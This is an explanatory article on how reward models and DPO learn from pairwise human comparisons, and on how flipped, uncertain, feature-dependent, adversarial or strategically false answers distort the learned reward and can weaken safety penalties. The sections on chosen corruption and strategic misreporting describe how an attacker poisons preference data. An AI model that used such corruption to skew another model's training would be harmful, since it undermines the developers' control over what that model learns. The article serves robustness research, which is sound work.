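# Learning rewards from wrong or misleading pairwise answers, and when safe behaviour is still guaranteed

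## How a system learns a reward from pairwise answers

Learning from pairwise answers is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should aim for. People compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better, and a learning algorithm turns many such answers into a numerical goal. The method is widely used for language models, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) trace several of ChatGPT's skills to it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Some answers are wrong, through carelessness or ill will, and the system then trains towards a goal that differs from the one people had in mind. How much harm follows depends on what the answers control, which varies a good deal between systems.

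### Policies, rewards and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, often with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

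Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that scores well but nobody wants. Instead, they showed raters two video clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. The rater's choice is a pairwise answer. Each answer took three to five seconds, and answers on less than 1% of the system's experience were enough to train it to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

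Raters could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half an answer for each. If they called the clips impossible to compare, the researchers dropped the pair. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep the incomparable pairs, since a rater with several objectives may find that neither trajectory is better on all of them. However, they prove that no model meeting their requirements has a convex fitting problem, so a search for the best fit can stop at a worse one.

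### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from answers to numbers, a system needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the reward difference r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 for equal rewards, 0.73 for a reward difference of 1, 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences and the predictions unchanged, so answers can determine rewards only up to an added constant.

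The algorithm fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, adjusting them until the answers people gave are as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the current model assigns A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, so that it predicts A with probability 0.88. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.13 and the difference in rewards gets a push of 0.12 upwards. If the rater picks B, the loss is 2.13 and the push is 0.88 downwards, about seven times as large, because the model didn't expect that answer. With 100 answers on this pair, 88 for A and 12 for B, the pushes cancel at a difference of 2, so the fit stays there.

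Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so 5% of answers are wrong even when the right choice is obvious. If A's reward is higher by 2, the model then predicts that the rater will choose A with probability 0.84. This probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

The result of maximum likelihood depends on whether the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. It cannot hold for raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers produce that cycle. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the assumption fails, the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true answer frequencies, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how badly one probability distribution predicts another. In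 their test on synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probability was 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 when it did not. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

Even when the model is correct, a policy based on the learned reward can perform badly. Zhu and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the estimation error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. This guarantee covers only the feature directions in which the compared pairs differed. The estimated reward of an action that hardly appears in the data can be far too high, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which such a policy has an expected shortfall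 of at least 0.1 for any number of answers above one. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the estimates for actions that the comparisons cover poorly.

### Learning the whole reward, or the policy itself

Christiano and colleagues learn the entire reward function from answers. While the policy acts and trains on the current reward estimate, people compare pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and a neural network refits the reward to all the answers collected so far.

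Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for language models, drops the separate reward network. The starting point is the usual training objective: maximise reward, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is normally the model before this stage of training. The best policy for that objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy:

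r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only reward differences. This leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities, which ordinary supervised training can minimise. A mistaken answer directly shifts the policy's odds of one response against the other. If β = 0.5 and the fitted reward difference is 2 in favour of A, the trained policy raises the odds of A against B by a factor of e^4, about 55, over the reference model.

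Whichever route a developer takes, the fitted reward depends on the answers, and nothing else in the method corrects for them when they are wrong. If raters consistently prefer clips in which a robot breaks vases, the reward will favour broken vases.

### Learning only the weights

The alternative is to supply the component rewards beforehand and let answers decide only how much each one counts. Picture a delivery robot in a building where people sometimes need help. One reward function gives a point for each parcel delivered, another a point for each person helped. Each of these, taken by itself, is a marginal objective. A weight vector w, here two non-negative numbers, turns them into the aggregate reward on which the robot trains: w₁ times the parcel points plus w₂ times the helping points. Suppose the robot has four policies to choose from, with these invented returns:

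| Policy | Parcels | People helped | Aggregate at w = (0.8, 0.2) | At w = (0.5, 0.5) | At w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Mostly courier | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Helper | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Courier, Balanced and Helper form the convex coverage set, the policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector. Mostly courier is never optimal, although no other policy in the table beats it on both counts. A robot that follows Courier in one run out of three and Balanced in the rest would do better than Mostly courier, delivering 8 parcels and helping 5.3 people on average.

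*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine owner in a similar position, who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals although no weighted sum would select it. A person cannot express this preference through answers that set only weights. The literature also uses the term "convex coverage set" slightly loosely. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses it only for a subset that contains at least one optimal policy for each weight vector, and calls the full set of optimal policies the convex hull. The full set matters for safety because training may end on any of several tied policies.

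Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning). It first learns the marginal objectives by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. For each expert, a neural network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy in training, while the policy learns to behave so that the network can't tell the two apart. The network's scoring function then becomes that expert's reward. Designers can also add a hand-written reward. In the Delivery test, a 16 × 16 grid with 50 time steps, a hand-written reward gave one point per package. One demonstrator helped people and another cleaned dirty tiles, and both tried not to step on vases.

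From then on, the marginal objectives stay fixed and MORAL learns only the weights. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats all non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely before any answer arrives. It predicts answers by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to aggregate rewards. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply each weight vector's probability by the probability of that answer under that vector.

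In the robot example, a single answer can change which policy is best. Suppose the three weight vectors in the table are equally likely at first, so that the average weight on parcels is 0.5 and Balanced is the best policy. A rater compares a Courier run with a Helper run and picks Courier. Under the three vectors, this answer had probabilities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The update raises the average weight on parcels to 0.70 and makes Courier the best policy. If the rewards are first divided by 10, the same answer raises the average only to 0.55, and Balanced remains the best policy. Peschl and colleagues rescale rewards for this reason, dividing each learned reward by the return of the policy that imitates its expert.

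MORAL also selects its questions. For a pair of trajectories, it computes how much probability each possible answer would remove from the distribution over weights and takes the smaller amount. It then selects the pair for which that amount is largest, so that either answer rules out a good deal. Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so it searches random pairs from the current policy's runs. Under Bradley–Terry, two identical trajectories reach the highest possible score, 0.5, even though the answer would be worthless. To estimate the distribution over weights, the code uses a simpler likelihood, which is 1 for every weight vector that agrees with an answer and exponentially lower for the others. If the query rule also used this likelihood, identical trajectories would score zero.

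Between questions, the policy trains on the posterior mean reward, which is the aggregate reward computed with the average weights from the current distribution. In the Delivery runs, a program answered 25 questions over eight million time steps. Peschl and colleagues also tried random answers and answers that favoured broken vases.

A smaller test compared MORAL with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns the whole reward from answers. The system had to lead six lost people to safety and otherwise spend its time at a fire extinguisher. With 25 answers, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. With 1,000 answers, the other method saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. However, MORAL had a large advantage because it also received the hand-written extinguisher reward and 50 demonstrations of rescue. This extra information accounts for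 some of the difference in the number of answers.

When a system has several objectives, it can use pairwise answers to learn the component rewards, not just their weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rater receives a weight vector and states which trajectory is better under it. The system learns the component rewards from these answers, so wrong answers can distort those rewards too.

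### Two meanings of safety

A policy is safe if it satisfies a stated constraint, and there are two main kinds of constraint. The first forbids a state or an action outright. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a motor whose torque must stay under a limit at every step, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. The second assigns a cost to bad events and limits the expected total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations, in part because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as return.

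A policy can meet an expected-cost limit and still do serious damage. If the robot's limit is an average of 0.1 broken vases per run, a policy that breaks none in 99 runs and ten in the hundredth meets it exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proves an expected-cost guarantee, states that single trajectories may exceed the limit, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires the constraint at every step for this reason. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, however, any policy that meets the limit avoids the costly event with probability 1. A limit on the expected number of entries into a forbidden state also caps the probability of entering it at all, as Wachi and colleagues note, so a limit of 0.01 leaves at most a 1% chance.

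The difference matters once safety becomes one of the weighted objectives. A standard way to enforce a cost limit is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, where Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. Training raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. With λ fixed, the best policy incurs the cost wherever the extra reward is greater than λ times the cost. If pairwise answers set λ, wrong answers can make the penalty for breaking vases too small. They can't weaken an outright ban this way, because a ban doesn't depend on λ.

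## The kinds of wrong answer

An answer is wrong only relative to a correct one. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) take the correct answer from a reward function that the experimenter knows. They describe a rater by a noise function N(A, B), the probability that the rater reverses the correct answer when comparing clips A and B. The kinds of wrong answer differ mostly in what this probability depends on. It may be the same for every pair, or vary with the reward difference, with what the clips show, or with who is answering. A fixed probability no longer describes the errors well once somebody deliberately picks which answers to falsify.

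### Constant flips and random answers

The simplest assumption is that N is the same for every pair. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning algorithms on simulated raters, one type of rater reverses its answers with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a way to filter out wrong answers, defines mistakes the same way. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) also use this definition for language-model data.

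Christiano and colleagues assumed occasional random answers instead, and about half of those are right by luck. Let P be the probability that an attentive rater chooses A. The two assumptions then give these probabilities of choosing A:

Flips at rate ε: (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Random answers at rate p: p/2 + (1 − p)P

The two lines are identical for every P when ε = p/2, so the random-answer rate of 0.1 is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05. A test with 30% random answers has half as many reversed answers as one with a 30% flip rate, although both could be called "30% noise". Random answering can't produce a flip rate above 0.5, the rate for a rater who tosses a coin every time.

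### Uncertainty between close options

People also hesitate when two options are about equally good. Im and Li represent this uncertainty by dividing the reward difference by a number ω before applying the logistic function. With ω = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a larger ω makes every answer more random. The table shows how often each of three raters favours the worse option.

| Rater | Reward difference 0.2 | Difference 2 | Difference 6 |
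|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, except for 5% flips | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry, ω = 1 | 45% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, then 5% flips | 46% | 16% | 5% |

Obvious comparisons distinguish the two kinds of error. Uncertainty causes almost no errors at a difference of 6, so the 5% of answers that are still wrong there must be flips. The two kinds also affect the learned reward differently. Given enough answers from an uncertain rater, fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model yields the true rewards divided by ω, which preserves their ranking.

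A noise rate of this kind depends on the pairs as much as on the rater. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated such raters on two datasets. To get 20% wrong answers, they had to set the equivalent of ω to 0.90 for summaries of Reddit posts but only 0.53 for chatbot dialogues, so the same ω would have produced more wrong answers on the dialogues.

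### Errors that depend on what the clips show

Suppose a rater cannot see the corner of the room where the delivery robot breaks vases. She answers correctly except when a broken vase decides the comparison. In those cases she is always wrong, so asking her more questions repeats the error. Li and colleagues call this feature-dependent noise, meaning that the probability of a reversed answer varies with features of the behaviour. Strictly speaking, uncertainty between options with similar rewards is a special case, because the reward is computed from the behaviour.

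They simulated several versions. One reverses more answers when two clips are similar, and another reverses answers at a rate that depends on how much force the robot's joints apply. A third, margin-dependent noise, reverses every answer on pairs that the current reward estimate scores almost equally. This is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, which at worst makes answers on near ties wrong half the time.

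The same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage. In CartPole, where the system balances a pole on a moving cart, Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as the rater. It got 45.8% of its answers wrong, yet the system learned the task, with a return of −201. When answers were instead flipped at a constant rate of 45.8%, the system failed, with a return of −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images that looked almost alike, where a reversed answer does little harm.

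Feature-dependent errors can also be worse than constant flips. In a simulated running task with 40% wrong answers, the average return over five runs was 309 with constant flips, but 0.04 when the errors fell on pairs that were similar and also close in estimated reward. The system used *RIME*'s filter, which was built for constant flips, so part of the loss may come from the filter.

For language models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm, at equal noise rates, among constant flips, uncertainty, and a rater who misjudges each response's reward by a random amount. But none of these raters had a blind spot for a particular feature, so the result is weak evidence about feature-dependent noise.

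### Reliably wrong raters

Some raters are wrong more than half the time. They may have misread the instructions, or they may be marking the worse clip on purpose. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value α and multiply the reward difference by it in the Bradley–Terry formula. A value of 1 describes an ordinary rater, and 0 describes one who answers at random. A rater with a value of −1 picks the worse option more often when the right answer is more obvious, from 55% of the time at a reward difference of 0.2 to 88% at a difference of 2.

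Adversarial raters' answers are useful because reversing them gives data as good as an ordinary rater's, whereas random answers provide no information. But it is hard to know whose answers to reverse. Changing the signs of both the rewards and the trust values leaves every predicted probability the same, so the answers fit equally well whichever group is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones.

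### Chosen corruption and strategic answers

In adversarial corruption, an attacker chooses which answers to falsify. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the complete dataset and arbitrarily change both the recorded behaviour and the answers in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. Here ε limits the total share of comparisons altered, whereas a random flip rate is the probability that each answer is reversed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers concern broken vases. Random flips at a rate of 5% would reverse about 50 answers, about 3 of them on vases. An attacker who can alter 5% of the comparisons could reverse 50 of the 60 vase answers, or 83%.

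An attacker who chooses the wrong answers doesn't always do more harm than constant flips. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the correct answers and tried to get wrong ones past *RIME*'s filter. With 20% wrong answers in a walking task, the system's return was higher under this attack than under constant flips, at 822 against 633. With 40% wrong answers in the running task, it was far lower under the attack, at 26 against 309.

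In strategic misreporting, the rater wants a particular outcome and gives whatever answers will bring it about, which distinguishes it from both sabotage and error. Suppose the delivery robot averages the weights it infers from two raters, one of whom puts a weight of 0.2 on parcels and the other 0.5. If both are honest, the average is 0.35 and Helper is the best policy, with an aggregate reward of 7.2 against 7.0 for Balanced. The second rater prefers Balanced, so she answers as though her weight were 0.8, which raises the average to 0.5 and leads the robot to choose Balanced. To do this, she has to claim that a Courier run beats a Balanced run, though she thinks the opposite. She has no fixed flip rate, because her best answers depend on what she expects the other rater to say and on how the system combines their answers.

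### Disagreements that are not mistakes

These definitions all assume that each comparison has one correct answer, which isn't true when raters sincerely want different things. Suppose the members of a group give parcels a weight of 0.8, while one dissenter gives helping people a weight of 0.8. The group ranks the robot's four policies, from best to worst, as Courier, Mostly courier, Balanced and Helper, and the dissenter ranks them in reverse. She is a reliably wrong rater when measured against the group, even though all her answers are sincere.

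A model with one shared reward has no other way to describe her. If most of her comparisons are of this sort, the method of Hosseini and colleagues will tend to give her a negative trust value and count her votes for helping people as votes against it. It has only one trust value per rater, so it would also reverse her answers about vases, even if everyone agrees that vases should stay whole. Comparisons in which one run is better on both counts would help to identify her, because she would side with the group and a rater who reverses everything would not. An attacker could still pass this test by answering the easy questions honestly.

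In close calls, the dissenting answers keep the estimated reward difference small. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry model estimates the difference as log(60/40), or 0.41. If someone "corrects" the other 40 answers to match the majority, that information is lost and the fitted difference grows without limit.

A 60–40 split on a single pair could come from a near tie or equally from an obvious comparison with a flip rate of 0.4. Telling the two apart requires looking at other pairs. If raters nearly always agree on obvious cases, the flip rate is low and the split reflects a near tie. Letting raters declare ties would also help, but Gao and colleagues note that text datasets usually don't allow them.

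### Noise in real datasets

Nobody knows the true reward behind a dataset of human answers, so researchers get a second opinion and report how often it differs. Gao and colleagues collected such figures from earlier work, counting an answer as noisy if it contradicts a reference such as an expert's judgement. The noise rates were 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and 21% to 37% for reward models across four datasets.

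*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

A disagreement rate differs from a flip rate because either rater may be wrong. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The 27% disagreement at OpenAI would then mean a flip rate of 16% for each labeller. Anthropic's 37% disagreement between researchers and crowd workers would mean a flip rate of 25% if both groups were equally fallible. The crowd workers' flip rate would be 37% only if the researchers were never wrong. Counting differences in values as errors makes these estimates too high, but they also miss any mistakes that both raters share.

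The same caution applies to the often repeated figure that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, contains more than 25% noise. Im and Li report this as a concern, citing the study by Wang and colleagues and one that Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*.

Wang and colleagues based their estimate on reward models rather than new human labels. They trained ten models on the dataset, each with the data in a different order, and compared the scores the models gave to the two responses in each pair. For about 25% of pairs, the average score was higher for the response that the original rater had rejected. They say only that these labels may be incorrect.

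GPT-4 then labelled a separate validation set. It agreed with the original rater on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest scores, 54% of those with scores near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. The scores evidently pick out doubtful labels. But the pairs just below zero are mostly close calls, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. Reward models also learn the prevailing pattern in their data, so sincere minority answers can get negative scores.

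Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 randomly chosen pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as additional options, and used the majority's answer. The majority preferred the originally rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, the first figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so it supports "about a quarter" but not "more than a quarter". Also counting the pairs with two bad responses would support the stronger claim, since it would bring the total to half.

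The three relabellers also agreed only moderately with each other. Their kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If their majority verdict was wrong 10% of the time, independently of the original rater's errors, an original error rate of about 19% would be enough to produce 25% disagreement.

Of the pairs on which the relabellers had low agreement, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% to clear mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion. In one example, a user wants more things to do in San Diego, and one response suggests Legoland while the other suggests shops and craft beer. They give no such breakdown for the pairs in which the majority preferred the rejected response, so it is unknown how much of that 25% is plain error.

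## What random errors do when there are many answers

Developers train language models on datasets in which perhaps a quarter of the answers are wrong, and the models still improve. This is partly because random errors tend to cancel when there are many answers. Suppose that every answer has the same flip rate ε and that each pair has enough answers to make sampling error negligible. The learned reward then puts the two options in the right order, but it understates the difference between them, and it understates large differences the most.

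### Flips keep the order and shrink the differences

Let p be the probability that a rater prefers A to B before any flip. As before, flips at rate ε turn this into the observed probability:

p′ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from each side gives:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

A flip rate of ε therefore multiplies the favourite's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. If 90% of answers would favour A without flips, its lead is 40 points. A flip rate of 0.2 cuts that lead to 24 points, so 74% of the recorded answers favour A. The favourite stays ahead at any flip rate below one half. At one half, every pair splits evenly and the answers no longer show which option is favoured, and above one half the wrong option leads.

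Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does not correct for flips and converts the observed probability p′ directly into a reward difference, ln(p′/(1 − p′)). Even when the right choice is obvious, p′ cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the inferred difference cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact formula connecting true and inferred differences, and the values below follow from it.

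| True difference | Inferred at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

At ε = 0.2, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 0.99, and no difference comes out above 1.39. Very small differences shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their true size, which is 60% here, while a difference of 20 shrinks to 7%. Uncertainty between close options distorts rewards less, because it keeps the differences in proportion.

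The distortion also affects the policy. With DPO at β = 0.5, a reward difference of 2 should raise the odds of the better response by a factor of 55 over the reference model. With a flip rate of 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of only 7. A developer could lower β to compensate, but large reward differences would still be underestimated relative to small ones.

The table treats each pair separately, but across several pairs the shrunken differences no longer add up. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then at ε = 0.2 each difference of 1 shrinks to 0.57, for a total of 1.14, but comparing the first and last answers directly gives 0.99. No single set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the learned rewards are a compromise that depends on which pairs raters judged most often.

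### A correct order can still favour a dangerous gamble

Knowing the order of outcomes is enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are certain. But many actions have uncertain outcomes, and their value depends on how good or bad each outcome is. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a system can choose a safe baseline worth 0, or a gamble with a 90% chance of an outcome worth +1 and a 10% chance of one worth −20. The gamble's expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the system should decline it. Raters compare each outcome separately with the baseline and never judge the gamble as a whole, and each answer has a 20% chance of being flipped. As the number of answers grows, the learned rewards approach +0.57 for the good outcome and −1.39 for the bad one. These rewards put all three outcomes in the right order, but they give the gamble an expected reward of 0.9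 × 0.57 − 0.1 × 1.39, or about +0.37, so a system that maximises the learned reward takes it.

Lowering the flip rate helps little. The gamble looks bad only if the learned loss is more than nine times the learned gain, and a flip rate of about 1 in 8,000 is enough to bring the ratio below nine. At a rate of 0.01, the learned value is even slightly higher, at +0.42, because so few flips barely shrink the gain but still cap the loss at 4.6.

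Asking for different comparisons can correct this, but collecting more answers of the same kind can't. Suppose raters also judge intermediate outcomes worth −1, −2 and so on down to −20, comparing each only with the next. The learned reward then falls by 0.57 per step, which puts the disaster at −11.4 and the gamble at −0.63, the correct sign. Asking raters to compare the whole gamble with the baseline would also work, since 65% of the recorded answers would favour the baseline.

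Comparisons with a single baseline measure disasters badly even without flips. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater would prefer this disaster to the baseline about twice in a billion answers, so in practice all her answers would favour the baseline. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference then grows without limit, so the learned value depends on when training stops. With flips, the estimate is finite but far too small. When the answers are used to set the penalty for a safety violation, the same shrinkage makes the learned penalty too low.

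### Why errors rise steeply near one half

With a limited number of answers, chance matters again. On a fairly close pair, the share of answers favouring A varies from sample to sample by about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of answers. Flips barely affect this variation, but they multiply the preferred option's lead by 1 − 2ε. Restoring the original ratio of lead to variation takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers.

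| Flip rate | Answers needed, relative to no flips | Flip-free answers equivalent to 10,000 | Chance that a majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6,400 | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 1,600 | about 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 400 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 0 | 50% |

The last column describes a majority vote among 101 raters who judge the same pair, when the right choice is obvious and only flips cause errors. The vote is almost always right up to a flip rate of 0.3. Its error rate rises by 14 percentage points as the flip rate goes from 0.4 to 0.45, and by another 34 from 0.45 to 0.5.

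Information falls fastest at low flip rates. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.1 loses as much information as discarding 3,600 of 10,000 answers, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 loses only as much as discarding 300. The early losses do no visible harm because 101 answers are far more than an obvious question needs, but errors rise steeply once that surplus is gone.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many answers there are. With three raters, a majority vote is wrong 22% of the time at a flip rate of 0.3, and 35% at 0.4. With one rater, the error rate equals the flip rate ε, so the curve is a straight line. MORAL uses only 25 questions, and its noise curve has a different shape.

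### Correcting for a known flip rate

An algorithm can undo the shrinkage if it has the right flip rate. One way is to include flips in the model, so that it predicts p′ instead of p, and then adjust the rewards until p′ matches the answers. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a loss that amounts to the same correction, with one version for reward models and another for DPO.

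Under this loss, an answer that strongly contradicts the current rewards has less influence, because it is more likely to be a flip. If a model rates A higher than B by 2 and a rater picks B, ordinary fitting pushes the difference down with a strength of 0.88. The corrected loss, at ε = 0.2, pushes it down with a strength of 0.23.

Large differences remain hard to measure even with this correction. At ε = 0.2, 78.9% of recorded answers favour A if the true difference is 4, and 80.0% do if it is 20. With 1,000 answers on the pair, the observed share has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data can't reliably show whether B is bad or catastrophic.

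Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum if the true flip rate is lower than the assumed one, provided that every rater would always give the same answer to a given pair without noise. Developers could then err on the high side when setting the assumed rate. The result fails for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, whose answers vary even without noise. With a true flip rate of 0.1 and a reward difference of 2, 80.5% of their answers favour A. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.2 allows for at most 80%, so no finite reward difference fits.

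Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss in a different way. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded answer and L_rev the loss for the opposite answer. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, minimises:

((1 − ε)L − εL_rev) / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss, averaged over possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the rater's real answer. In the example where A is ahead by 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for an answer of A and 2.13 for B. At ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.54 if the record shows A and 2.79 if it shows B. When the rater's real answer is A, the record shows A 80% of the time, so the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, which is again 0.13.

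The average is right, but each answer now has more influence, including the wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weight on every recorded answer grows by ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This increase is 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 4.5 at 0.45. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction on average, but less steadily.

They also prove that the error in the policy's parameters is at most a constant times

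(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of answers. Keeping this bound fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers, which gives the same multiples as in the table: about 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 6.25 at 0.3, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. The bound on lost reward grows with the flip rate in the same way, provided that responses from the starting model cover the relevant features well.

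The proof requires the flip rate to be the same for every pair, below one half and known in advance. The simple form of the bound applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to rescaling. For a general neural network, the bound contains a term that more data doesn't remove. The correction also doesn't help with errors that concentrate on one feature or that an attacker selects, because these don't average out.

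Conservative DPO (cDPO) is an older heuristic that minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, (1 − ε)L + εL_rev. This restrains overconfidence but shrinks reward differences further. When the flip rate is 0.2 and cDPO uses ε = 0.2, it has the same optimum as ordinary DPO at a flip rate of 0.32, so the cap on inferred differences falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared these methods on a simple task, in which GPT-2 large, an early language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They used 10,000 training pairs and flipped each answer with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average rewards were:

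| Method | Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clean | 0.99 |
| DPO | 40% flips | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 40% flips | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 40% flips | 0.99 |

When the researchers trained a separate reward model first and then the policy, flips cut the average reward from 0.99 to 0.78, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. The test favoured the robust loss because they gave it the exact flip rate and had removed all pairs with a reward difference of 0.1 or less.

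They also trained a Llama-2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, where nobody knows the true flip rate, and set ε to 0.1. Training raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO, compared with the starting model.

### Learning from answers on different pairs

Language-model datasets rarely contain 101 answers about the same pair, so training has to combine answers from different pairs that have something in common. Im and Li study when this works.

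In the mathematical model, each prompt calls for one of two single-token answers. The language model represents each prompt as a vector of length 1. Prompts that call for the first answer cluster around one direction, and the others cluster around a second. The vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are.

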